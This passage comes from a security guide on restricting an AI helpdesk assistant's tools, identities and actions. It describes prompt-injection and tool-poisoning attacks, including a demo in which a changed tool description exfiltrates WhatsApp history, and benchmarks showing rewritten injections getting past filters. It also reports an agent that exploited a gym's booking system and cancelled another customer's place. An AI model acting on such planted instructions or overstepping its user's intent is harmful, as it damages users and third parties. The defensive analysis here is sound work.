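On each path, the team also sends one request without a tenant, one with an unknown tenant, and one in which the model's output names a tenant other than the session's. The program should refuse all three. To test a cache, the team has to send the owner's request first and the other tenant's second. Some mix-ups happen only when two requests overlap, so part of the test should run with many tenants at once.

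The full set of tests belongs in a test environment with the production settings and artificial data. In production, two artificial tenants can run the main tests every hour, and a program can scan traces and outgoing replies for any marker code that appears outside its own tenant. None of these checks detects leaks through response times, so the team would also need a timing comparison like Gu and colleagues'. To test a fine-tuned model, the team has to put the markers in the training data before training starts.

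## Setting tool permissions and the identity behind each call

Asana's repaired server gives a connection no more rights than the person who authorised it. Version 2 of the invented helpdesk can't copy that rule, because the assistant is supposed to issue refunds and shoppers have no right to issue them. The team has to decide which rights the assistant holds and on whose authority it uses them. Under "excessive agency", OWASP lists rights beyond what the task needs.

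### Writing down what a change permits

A permission difference lists what the assistant can do after a change that it couldn't do before. Each tool has an entry with seven fields. Suppose the payment company has given the helpdesk provider a single key for all 400 shops, and the developers plan to build the refund tool on it. In version 1, every field would read "none".

| Field | What the tool and its key could do | What the task needs |
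|---|---|---|
| Tool | Refund tool, which calls the payment company | The same |
| Operation | Refunds, payouts and changes to bank details | Refunds only |
| Data reached | Payments at all 400 shops | One order, placed by the customer who wrote the ticket |
| Identity used | The helpdesk provider | The assistant, acting for one shop |
| Argument limits | 50 euros a refund | 50 euros a refund, and never more than the customer paid |
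| Total limits | None | 2,000 euros a day for the whole product |
| Expiry | Never | After a few minutes |

The refund tool doesn't offer payouts, so an attacker can't request one by planting an instruction. But the key allows payouts, and anyone who steals it or finds a bug in the tool's code could make them. So the reviewer should read the permissions in the payment company's console as well as the tool's description.

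Sometimes the team can remove a tool's argument instead of limiting it. If the refund tool always returns money to the card that paid for the order, it needs no field for a bank account. Someone impersonating a customer then can't collect the refund, although a real customer may still talk the assistant into an undeserved one.

The other tools need entries too. The order lookup needs the delivery status and the price but not the customer's telephone number, and the mail tool needs to reach only the person who wrote the ticket. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

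If a tool is already in service, the team can compare the operations the tool's credential allows with those in the last 30 days of traces. If the credential allows twelve and the assistant used two, someone should justify the other ten or withdraw them. Thirty days of traces may not include an operation the shop needs only at the end of the year, so it's safer to withdraw permissions one at a time.

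### How an assistant becomes a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a highly privileged component that is induced to use its privileges by someone who lacks them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an example in their May 2026 guidance, in which an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust this agent's output.

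An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The attacker then uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, actions an ordinary user could not take. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own trusted identity.

The payment system in this scenario confirms that the agent is allowed to approve payments, but no part of the system checks whether the person behind the request is allowed to. A delta review would have re-examined the agent's permissions each time another agent began to rely on it, because the same permissions could then allow more damage.

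If an agent takes requests from people with different rights, an attacker can use the agent's permissions without compromising anything. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

The invented helpdesk has this problem by design. Shoppers aren't allowed to issue refunds, but the assistant is, and any shopper can write to it. The refund tool therefore can't rely on the assistant's permission alone and must also check facts about the shopper and the order, such as who paid and how much.

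### Choosing an identity for the call

The order service can apply the right rule only if it knows who is asking. Three arrangements are common:

| Identity | What the order service can tell | What an attacker who fools the assistant might reach | Use in the invented helpdesk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The call comes from the helpdesk product | Every shop's orders | None for orders; acceptable for published help articles |
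| An employee's delegated authority | Which employee the assistant is working for | Whatever that employee has delegated | Drafts |
| The assistant's own identity, one per shop | Which shop's assistant is calling | Whatever that shop's assistant may use | Automatic replies and refunds |

Shared accounts are popular because they take little work to set up and suit background jobs. But after an incident, nobody can tell whose request led to which lookup, because every line in the order service's log has the same account name.

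Delegated authority works well when a logged-in person has asked for the work. The assistant can't exceed that person's rights, which would have protected the firewall logs. But an employee of the shoe shop may have the right to export the whole customer list, and an attacker could plant an instruction in a ticket to try to make the assistant export it. So the assistant should receive only those of the employee's rights that it needs for drafting.

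No user is logged in when the assistant sends an automatic reply. If the developers used the identity of the employee who switched the feature on, thousands of refunds would appear in the logs under that person's name, and the feature might stop working when they left the company. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and keeping a registry that ties each identity to authorised roles. They also advise replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

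A separate identity does not prevent a confused deputy. The procurement agent had a trusted identity, and it made the attacker's actions look normal.

### Exchanging a token instead of passing it on

Delegated authority usually works through OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. The application gets an access token from an authorisation server and sends it with each request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

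Suppose an employee of the shoe shop opens a ticket, and the assistant needs the order to write a draft. The assistant has the employee's token for the helpdesk. The order service is a separate system that trusts the same authorisation server. The simplest code would send the employee's token on to the order service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a safer procedure, which would work like this in the helpdesk:

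1. The program that runs the tools sends the employee's token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one. It includes the assistant's own token, names the order service as the destination, and requests only permission to read orders.
2. The authorisation server authenticates the program. Without this step, anyone who had stolen the employee's token could trade it for others.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this employee. The employee's token can include a field, `may_act`, that names who may.
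4. The authorisation server issues a new token for the order service alone. The token names the employee as the subject and the assistant as the actor, and it expires soon. In one of the standard's examples, the lifetime is 60 seconds.
5. The order service checks the token's destination, expiry and permissions, then decides whether to return this order.

The assistant's own token is optional in the standard. If the program leaves it out, the new token names only the employee, and the order service can't distinguish the assistant's calls from the employee's. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and use delegation for the case where the token names both. The reviewer should ask for delegation so that the order service's log shows which lookups the assistant made. The authorisation server controls whether the token names both, so the team has to check the tokens it receives.

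A single request for several permissions at several services covers every combination. If the program requests "read" and "refund" for both the order service and the payment service, it asks for four rights when it needs two. Two separate requests avoid this. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so withdrawing the employee's access may not cancel a token the server has already issued. This hardly matters if the new token lasts 60 seconds, but a token that lasts an hour leaves enough time to do damage.

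Passing on the original token is unsafe because the order service could then use it to act as the employee at the helpdesk. So could anyone who broke into the order service or found the token in its logs. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that passing on tokens can bypass controls such as rate limits, and that the receiving service's logs may show the wrong source for a request. If a service accepts tokens meant for other services, an attacker can also access it with a token stolen elsewhere.

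When one agent hands work to another, the new token can list the earlier actors in a nested history. Services must base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors as information. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for validating this history. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. Both are drafts, so a team with several agents can't yet assume that two suppliers will handle the history the same way.

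### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many teams connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, as Asana did. The current revision went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server can comply without having any. A reviewer may therefore be wrong to assume that a compliant server handles tokens safely.

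A server that follows the authorisation rules must check that each token is meant for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other. If it calls a further service, it needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Adopting this rule late can break existing installations. In *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, the developers of an open-source server accepted that consequence when they decided to remove token passing entirely.

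The protocol forbids passing the token on but doesn't list token exchange among the standards it builds on. A compliant order server might therefore use one shared account for all its callers, which would bring back the confused deputy problem. The reviewer has to ask what identity the server uses for its own calls.

Permissions can also accumulate. When a client lacks a permission, the server names the missing one, and the client should request a new token with that permission plus all those it requested before. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects this rule with long tasks that need more permissions along the way. The assistant doesn't lose access halfway through, but if it reads orders all morning and then issues one refund, it ends up with a token that allows both. If the server doesn't name the required permissions at the start, the client requests every permission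 the server lists. The permission difference should record the largest set of permissions that a token can reach.

Under the July revision, the protocol no longer has sessions. A server that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, hands out an identifier and gets it back as an ordinary tool argument. The model writes tool arguments, so a planted instruction could make it supply another user's identifier. The server should tie each cart to the user named in the verified token and reject the identifier from anyone else. A team that upgrades to this revision needs to check every tool that keeps data between calls.

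The Model Context Protocol also describes a confused deputy problem in servers that connect many client programs to one outside service under a single identity. Once a user has agreed to the connection, the outside service may skip its consent screen later. An attacker can register their own client, get the user to click a link, and obtain access without the user's approval. To prevent this, the connecting server must ask for consent separately for each client.

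### Checking each call outside the model

A token that permits refunds doesn't establish that a particular refund is allowed. The Model Context Protocol lists relying on a token's permissions alone, without further checks on the server, among common mistakes. A program outside the model should check every tool request before anything happens and refuse any request that no rule allows. For the invented refund tool, the rule could be:

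```
allow refund(order, amount) only if
    order.shop = session.shop
    and order.customer = ticket.verified_customer
    and amount > 0 and amount <= 50
    and amount <= order.paid - order.already_refunded
    and refunds_today + amount <= 2000
otherwise refuse
```

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The program takes everything else from the session, the ticket and the order records, just as it takes the tenant for a search from the session. If the system has only the sender's email address, `verified_customer` stays empty and the rule blocks the refund. The amount must also be positive, because in a careless implementation a refund of minus 500 euros would make room for another 500 under the daily cap.

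Refusing by default also blocks any tool that has no rule. If a developer adds a gift-voucher tool and forgets the rule, the assistant can't issue vouchers, and someone will probably notice the same day. If the program instead allowed any tool that had no rule, the vouchers would work in every demonstration, and nobody would notice that the limits were missing.

The program has to check each call when it happens. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's support-ticket scenario, the agent relied on cached authorisation decisions, so an attacker who compromised one component could use account functions that should have needed a fresh check. The agencies recommend sending every request through a central decision point. In the helpdesk, a ticket might wait in a queue for an hour while an employee refunds the same order by hand. If the program then relied on an approval from the start of that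 hour, the customer would get two refunds.

### From a limit per refund to a limit on the total

The proposed 50-euro limit applies to each refund separately, so with one refund on each of the 12,000 unaided tickets a month, the assistant could pay out 12,000 × 50 = 600,000 euros. The total could be higher, because the proposal doesn't stop an attacker from sending more emails or getting several refunds with one ticket. A cap of 2,000 euros a day reduces the worst case to 30 × 2,000 = 60,000 euros in a 30-day month, however many emails arrive.

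The cap also affects honest customers. The assistant handles about 400 tickets a day unaided, and 2,000 euros covers 40 refunds of 50 euros. If more than one ticket in ten deserves the full 50 euros, the money runs out before the end of the day and employees must handle the remaining refunds. Before setting the cap, the team should look at what employees have refunded on similar tickets, including in the weeks after Christmas. It can also set an alarm at half the cap. If someone responds to the alarm by switching refunds off the same day, that day's loss can't exceed 2,000 euros.

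If all 400 shops share a single daily cap of 2,000 euros, an attacker who uses it up at one shop stops automatic refunds at the other 399. An additional limit of 100 euros a day for each shop would prevent any shop from using more than 5% of the total and limit its loss to 3,000 euros in a 30-day month. The overall cap would still be necessary, because the shop limits alone would allow 400 × 100 = 40,000 euros a day.

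The program can exceed the cap when several runs happen at once. Suppose it has refunded 1,950 euros today and two runs each request 50. Each check finds that a total of 2,000 is within the cap, so both refunds go through and the total reaches 2,050. With hundreds of simultaneous requests, the excess could be much larger. The program should therefore check the total and reserve the amount in a single database operation, then release the amount if the payment fails. It should also give each refund a unique number, so that retrying after a lost response doesn't pay twice.

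The order lookup also needs a total limit. The tool program could restrict each run to one customer's orders and each shop to a set number of lookups an hour. With these limits, an attacker who exploited a bug in the customer check would get dozens of orders instead of the whole database.

### Harmless tools that do damage together

A separate rule for each tool can still permit a harmful sequence of calls. Suppose a later release of the invented helpdesk adds one tool that corrects a customer's delivery address and another that sends a free replacement for a lost parcel to the address on file. An impostor can use the first tool to enter a new address and the second to have the free replacement sent there, even though the second tool seems safe by itself because the shop already knows the address.

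*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that may need both to forward and to delete messages. If it forwards a message and then deletes it, it may be helping an attacker steal the message and remove the traces.

Adding a tool to a system that already has 30 creates 30 new pairs, most of which a reviewer can dismiss quickly. The reviewer looks for pairs in which one tool changes a fact that the other relies on, or reads data that the other can send out. For these pairs, the team can add a condition about earlier events, such as allowing no automatic replacement within 14 days of a change of address. Longer chains are harder to review because the new tool also forms 435 groups of three with the existing tools.

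Willison warns about mixing untrusted text with tools that act for a user, and his warning applies to every combination the reviewer hasn't examined. The assistant should therefore have only the tools it needs for the current kind of ticket. For instance, it doesn't need the address tool to answer a question about returns.

### Tools that other companies supply

If the helpdesk also connects a parcel-tracking tool from an outside company, that supplier writes the name and description the model reads when choosing tools. The description is in the context even if the assistant never calls the tool, so a malicious supplier can use it to plant instructions. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) called this "tool poisoning" and warned that it could lead to data theft and unauthorised actions. It listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the coding program Cursor among those susceptible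 at the time.

A tool's description can also mislead the model without containing hidden instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. The team can replace the tracking tool's description with one it writes itself.

The supplier can also change the definition after the team has approved it. PolicyLayer, a vendor, describes an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs that used a fact-of-the-day tool. On the second launch, the server supplied a new description with instructions for the assistant to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. The researchers used Cursor, but the method works with any client that remembers approvals and doesn't detect changed definitions. The demonstration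 did not affect real users.

The malicious server had no access to WhatsApp, so a reviewer who checked only that server's permissions would have seen a harmless source of trivia.

The usual remedy is version pinning, in which the team approves one exact version and the system uses no other. For a tool on its own servers, the team can record a checksum, a short value that changes when the files change. The operator of a remote tool can replace its code at any time, so the team can pin only the tool's definition, which consists of its name, description and arguments. The team stores the definition at approval and compares it with the current one at every connection. If they differ, the program switches the tool off until someone reviews the difference and approves the new definition.

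The tracking tool's definition can stay the same while its behaviour changes. For example, the tracking company might start to keep the data it receives, or an attacker who took over its server might plant instructions in the results. The Model Context Protocol also lists silently changing what a permission means as a common mistake. The limits on refunds and replies therefore have to hold even if an attacker controls the tracking tool.

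### Sending a tool only the data it needs

The tracking company can't lose or misuse data it never receives. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested how much unneeded personal data models put into tool calls. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B the same 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Each model got every request twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with detailed instructions to minimise sensitive data.

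| Model | Calls with unnecessary sensitive data, ordinary prompt | The same, with privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

In one call, a weather service received a street address and the note "cardiology appointment at 2pm", although the city would have been enough. The test used only 20 requests and models from 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current models, but the right-hand column is still a reason not to rely on the system prompt to prevent this. A team can check its own traces for the same problem.

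Li and Xu built a program that sits between the assistant and its tools, removing unneeded fields from each call and making others less precise. On 307 calls, it reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81–92%, and the tools could still accept all the rewritten arguments. The median delay was under two milliseconds. But the measure is their own, and a valid call doesn't always complete the user's task. Without an optional add-on, the program found only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers.

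The helpdesk can avoid most of the problem when it designs the tool. Tracking a parcel requires only the parcel number. If ordinary code copies that number from the order and the tool has no free-text field, the model has nowhere to put the customer's name or the reason she needs the shoes.

### What restriction costs

Limits sometimes stop legitimate work. Sequeira and Iqbal measured this for their own defence, Agent-Sentry, which learns from earlier legitimate runs how the agent normally uses its tools and where the arguments come from. It blocks calls that clearly don't fit these patterns. In unclear cases, it checks whether the argument values are on a list of known values from trusted sources. If the case is still unclear, a language model compares the action with the user's request.

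On two public benchmarks combined, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded. It allowed about 95% of legitimate runs (the paper gives both 95.1% and 95.4%). At 95.1%, the invented helpdesk would wrongly stop 588 of the 12,000 tickets it handles unaided each month, and employees would have to finish them. Nearly 6% of the otherwise successful injections would still get through. For refunds, the fixed rule is the better main defence because it enforces the caps whatever the model outputs. A learned check could also help with sequences that nobody thought to forbid.

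Stricter designs may complete fewer tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a benchmark in which CaMeL, a design that derives the permitted steps from the user's request and enforces them, completed none of the open-ended tasks. They are criticising a competitor, and open-ended tasks are probably the hardest for such a design. A helpdesk that looks up an order, issues a refund and writes a reply needs much less freedom, so it would probably fail fewer tasks under the same restrictions.

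The team can apply the refund rule to past tickets to estimate how many refunds it would block. Suppose employees issued 1,000 refunds on comparable tickets and the rule would have refused 80 of them. If most of the 80 were for more than 50 euros, the limit works as the owner intended. If most failed because the system couldn't verify the customer, the team should improve verification, since raising the limit wouldn't help those customers.

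## Deciding which model outputs may cause actions

The refund rule in the previous section applies to tool calls. Model output can also cause an action without a tool call if another program reads the text and acts on it. The reviewer therefore has to find everything that reads each output and work out how much harm a wrong output could do in each case.

### Following an output to its next reader

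The reviewer takes each piece of text the model produces, including labels and summaries, and asks what reads it next. For the invented helpdesk, the answers might be:

| Next reader | What can happen without a person's decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Nothing, if the person really reads it | An employee opens a draft |
| A renderer, which turns text into a displayed page | It loads images or link previews from other servers | A draft contains an image address |
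| A parser, which extracts values from text | Another program acts on the value | A script copies promised delivery dates into a calendar |
| A database | Later programs treat the stored value as a fact | A ticket summary becomes part of the customer's record |
| Another agent | It builds on a false statement | A reporting assistant reads the summaries |
| A payment system | Money moves | The refund tool pays a customer |

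Renderers are easy to overlook because displaying text seems passive, but in EchoLeak an automatic image request was enough to send data out.

The effects of a label can be just as easy to miss. Suppose a routing program moves every ticket the assistant labels "spam" to a folder that nobody opens. If the assistant gives a customer's complaint that label, the customer never receives an answer, and the shop may never find out about the mistake.

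A timer can also turn text into an action. For example, a manager who wants faster replies might switch on a setting that sends any draft nobody has opened for 24 hours. This can move the design into a riskier class even though the model and its instructions haven't changed, so the reviewer has to classify the whole route from the model to the effect.

Searching the source code for programs that read the model's output will miss exports and settings in other companies' software. A team can also put a unique, harmless marker in each output field of a test system, wait a day, and search emails, exports and connected services for it. Any unexpected place where a marker turns up belongs on the diagram.

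Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends structured outputs, which a program can validate before anything uses them. If the assistant may choose only from eight labels, the program can reject a sentence in the label field, but it can't detect that "damaged goods" is the wrong label for a pair of undamaged shoes. False statements can also spread between agents. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, overloaded agents start producing invented results, and other agents accept them as true.

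### Grading the effect

The agencies advise organisations to classify agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The scheme below splits impact into reach and value, and adds the delay before anyone notices a mistake. It leaves out likelihood, which can change with every new model.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The team can undo it alone | The team can correct it with someone else's help | Nobody can undo it |
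| Reach | One tenant's staff | One end customer | Many customers or several tenants |
| Value | No money | Up to 50 euros | More than 50 euros |
| Delay before detection | Hours | Up to a month | Longer, or nobody ever notices |

An output may take effect unattended if all four scores are low. If any score is medium and none is high, it takes effect after a delay. Any high score requires a person's approval, and the team prohibits the action altogether if both reversibility and reach are high. For the invented helpdesk, this gives:

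| Output | Reversibility | Reach | Value | Detection | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label that only staff see | Low | Low | Low | Low | Unattended |
| Reply written only from help articles | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Delay |
| Refund within the limits, to the card that paid | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Delay |
| Free-text reply written with orders and old emails | High | Medium | Low | High | Approval |
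| Email to all of a shop's customers | High | High | Low | Low | Prohibited |

The two kinds of reply differ in what they could contain. The shop can correct a reply that gives the wrong returns period, but it can't take back another customer's address, and the recipient may not report the disclosure. The "spam" label would also need approval, because a complaint wrongly labelled as spam might go unnoticed.

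The worst score determines the result because three low scores don't make an irreversible disclosure any less serious. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a clinic would probably set stricter ones. Each score applies to a single output, so the spending caps from the previous section are still necessary.

According to the agencies, designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise, a planted instruction could cause the model to treat an unusual refund as routine. Ordinary code should determine how each action is handled, based on the tool, its arguments and the sources in the context. The model may still pass uncertain tickets to an employee, but it must not be able to skip an approval.

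A delay helps only if someone or something checks the waiting actions. The invented assistant would send about 17 replies an hour, so a two-hour delay keeps about 33 in the queue. A program could look for patterns across them, such as the same unfamiliar link in five replies, and an employee could stop the whole queue with one switch. The Digital Transformation Agency calls for such kill switches and for automatic rollbacks. A two-hour delay achieves little overnight if nobody is there to respond to an alarm, so only working hours should count toward the delay.

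For refunds, the team has to delay the confirmation email as well as the payment. Otherwise, the customer already has a written promise when an employee cancels the refund.

### What an employee's approval achieves

It might seem safest to have employees approve all 12,000 replies that the assistant would send unaided each month. At 30 seconds each, this takes 100 hours. If 0.5% of the replies contain a serious error, an invented rate, the assistant would send 60 bad replies a month without approval. How many of these the 100 hours prevent depends on how many the employees catch:

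| Share of errors caught | Errors caught a month | Errors still sent | Hours of reading per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 48 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 13.6% | 8 | 52 | 12.3 |

The bottom row uses the refusal rate from Anthropic's coding-assistant study, mentioned earlier, only to show how low the share can be. A helpdesk employee would see one bad reply in 200, or one for every 100 minutes of reading, and few people stay attentive for that long. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, but they don't measure how often.

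Neither source compares approval screens, so the case for any particular layout rests on reasoning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that showing where data came from may make human checks more effective. For a refund, the screen could show:

- Action: pay 38 euros to the card used for this order
- Customer's reason: the parcel never arrived (from the email)
- Tracking record: delivered on 3 May (from the parcel company)

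An employee can see the contradiction in a few seconds. If the screen showed only the model's summary, "refund for lost parcel", the employee would have to open two other records to find it. Ordinary code should fill in these fields, because a planted instruction could also influence the model's summary. It's also sensible to leave out an "approve all" button and to treat unanswered requests as refused.

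The team can measure how often its employees catch bad drafts by mixing artificial ones into their work and making sure the system never sends them. If employees catch 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The test drafts also make errors more frequent, which may keep employees more alert.

Another option is to have a second agent approve actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad actions independently, both miss only 1%. But if both are the same model given the same email, an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the other, so the combined miss rate could be close to 10%. A second agent is more useful if it receives only the proposed action and the order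 records.

Employees will judge approval requests better if they get fewer of them and have more time for each. To reduce the number of requests, the team has to limit what most of the model's replies can do, so that those replies no longer need approval.

### Designs that restrict what a planted instruction can trigger

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs based on this principle and apply them to ten products. For a customer-service chatbot, they choose a fixed list of actions and a step that removes the customer's text from the context before the model replies.

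With a fixed action list, the model only selects from actions that developers have prepared. In the invented helpdesk, a late parcel could go through these steps:

1. The model reads the ticket and outputs one category, such as "late parcel".
2. Ordinary code rejects anything that isn't on the list of categories.
3. The code looks up the verified customer's order and its tracking status.
4. The code enters the status in a prepared reply and sends it.

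A planted instruction can make the model choose the wrong category, but the sender could have got the same result by asking about a late parcel. The reply can't contain another customer's address because the code takes every value from the verified customer's order. However, a customer who asks about two problems may get an answer to only one, and the replies will be formulaic.

In a more flexible design, the model writes a plan before it reads any outside content. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, and the system permits only those. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email contains.

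This protects the user from outside content, but it doesn't help when the user is the attacker. In the helpdesk, the ticket is both the request and the untrusted content, so the stranger who wrote it influences any plan based on it. The plan has to come from the developers, as with the fixed list, or from an employee who asks the assistant to do something about the ticket.

A further design divides the work between two models. The privileged model can request tool calls but never receives untrusted text, which may contain planted instructions. A quarantined model with no tools processes that text instead. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `ORDER`. The privileged model uses only these names, and the program inserts the actual values when it calls a tool.

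CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this and also tracks where data came from. In the helpdesk, it might work like this:

1. An employee writes, "Refund the late parcel in this ticket and tell the customer."
2. The privileged model, which sees only this sentence, writes a short program that finds the order number, looks up the order, issues the refund and sends a reply.
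3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns an order number.
4. The system that runs the program tags the number as coming from the ticket, and every value calculated from it keeps that tag.
5. Before each tool call, the system checks the tags against a policy. The policy might forbid any value from internal staff notes in an email to a customer.

Someone has to write that policy for every tool, and the protection is only as good as the policy.

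Even with a fixed program, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the program then uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, describes a case in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the program sends it. Tags can prevent this, but tags that follow only the data can miss information revealed by the program's choices. Suppose the program checks whether a staff note mentions suspected fraud, then sends one of two prepared replies. Neither reply contains text from the note, but a customer who knows both versions can tell whether the note mentions fraud. Each such choice reveals one bit, and ten independent choices could distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

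Therefore, none of these designs can easily protect the wording of a free-text reply. Sequeira and colleagues exclude this problem from the scope of their defence, Agent-Sentry, which intercepts tool calls. If a planted instruction only makes a summary wrong or adds a fraudulent link to an answer, there may be no tool call to block. Sending an automatic email reply does require a tool call, but the mail tool and the recipient are both legitimate. A reply prepared in advance avoids the problem because the model doesn't write it.

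### Security and task completion in tests

Researchers often compare these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as paying bills and booking travel, in which outside content contains planted instructions. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on three of AgentDojo's task groups with five models. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and a program that rewrote each planted instruction for up to six rounds, with each version's success rate as its only feedback.

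Rewriting the attacks weakened filters most. PIGuard, which removes suspicious sentences, stopped every standard attack against GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. The success rate of attacks against DRIFT, which plans in advance and uses a model to check deviations from the plan, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Rewording alone can't defeat it if its policies are correct, because it checks where a value came from, not how the text sounds. But it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models.

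Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more of the decision to outside content. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything, 63.9% when it left out details such as the amount, and 87.5% when it left the action itself open. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but results for other models and defences mostly followed the same order. A helpdesk request such as "Deal with this ticket" leaves the action open, so it falls in the most exposed group unless the developers set the possible actions in advance.

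AgentDojo favours designs that plan in advance, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require it. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
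|---|---|---|---|
| None | No restriction | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance and checks deviations | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes a program in advance and tracks data | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other models. Its perfect security score means little here, since an assistant that was switched off would also complete no tasks and allow no successful attacks. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed program. CaMeL also needs many policies written for each group of tasks, which is why Ma and colleagues didn't test it on AgentDyn themselves.

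These percentages call for some caution. GPT-4o is an old model, which Li and colleagues chose because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack in training. They also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so they did not test any defence in combination with human approval. The teams behind the two benchmarks overlap, and some of their members developed DRIFT and another tested defence, ROPE. ROPE also checks where values come from, and it did well in AutoDojo with little loss in completed tasks. A comparison by an outside team would make that result more convincing.

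A helpdesk that mostly handles late parcels and returns is probably closer to AgentDojo, where agents can usually plan in advance, than to AgentDyn. The team can check this by counting the past tickets that each prepared sequence of steps would have resolved.

The SC Media article, from April 2026 or later, reported no mainstream adoption of such designs. It said that Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI used neither CaMeL nor the two-model design, and that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed. Most of these products write code, which often requires changes of plan, so the list is weak evidence about customer service. The article also can't rule out adoption later in the year. A team that wanted CaMeL would probably have had to build much of it, whereas a fixed action list needs only ordinary code.

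### Errors without an attacker

An assistant can also take a harmful action when nobody has planted an instruction. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Engadget, August 2026) relays an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report about a man who asked his AI assistant to get him into a morning gym class. The assistant exploited a flaw in the booking software to reserve classes months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow. It also found that the software let one customer cancel another's place, and it tested this on someone on the waiting list, which moved the man from fourth to third. He asked the assistant to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

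The story comes from the man himself. Engadget names Anthropic as the company behind the agent and reports that neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had responded to its questions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, cited the case as an example of an agent achieving a goal in a way its user had not intended. It recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, especially those that might affect other people. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) links the case to disclosures that agents used hacking and deception in controlled tests. Engadget also mentions an OpenAI agent that ran loose on the internet for a week.

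Planning before reading outside content might not have helped in the gym case, because the model could have included the cancellation in its plan. Designs that defend against planted instructions assume that the plan matches what the user wants. A tool that could only book a class or join a waiting list would have prevented the cancellation, as would a check in the gym's software. The grading scheme requires approval for actions that nobody can undo, so the man would have seen "cancel another customer's place" before it happened. The team has to determine whether each action is reversible when it designs the tool, since the assistant received this information only after the cancellation.

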